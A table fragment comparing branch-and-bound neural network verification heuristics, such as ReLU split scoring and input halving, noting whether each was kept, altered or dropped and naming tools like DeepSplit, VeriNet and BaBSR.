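| Score only a ReLU's own effect on the output | Altered: the score includes effects on later ReLUs | DeepSplit | Henriksen and Lomuscio |
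| Choose a ReLU without trying the split | Dropped | α,β-CROWN, with filtered smart branching | Davis and colleagues |
| Split layer by layer (2020 version) | Dropped | VeriNet | Henriksen |
| Finish one branch before starting another | Dropped | BaBSR | *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* |
| Add a split's sign constraint to a linear program over the original box | Altered: the constraint becomes a face of a new box | DCut | Hjort and Rezine |
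| Halve inputs on small networks, as Neurify probably did on ACAS Xu | Kept, with a new rule for choosing the input | Shadow-price splitting | Rubies-Royo and colleagues |
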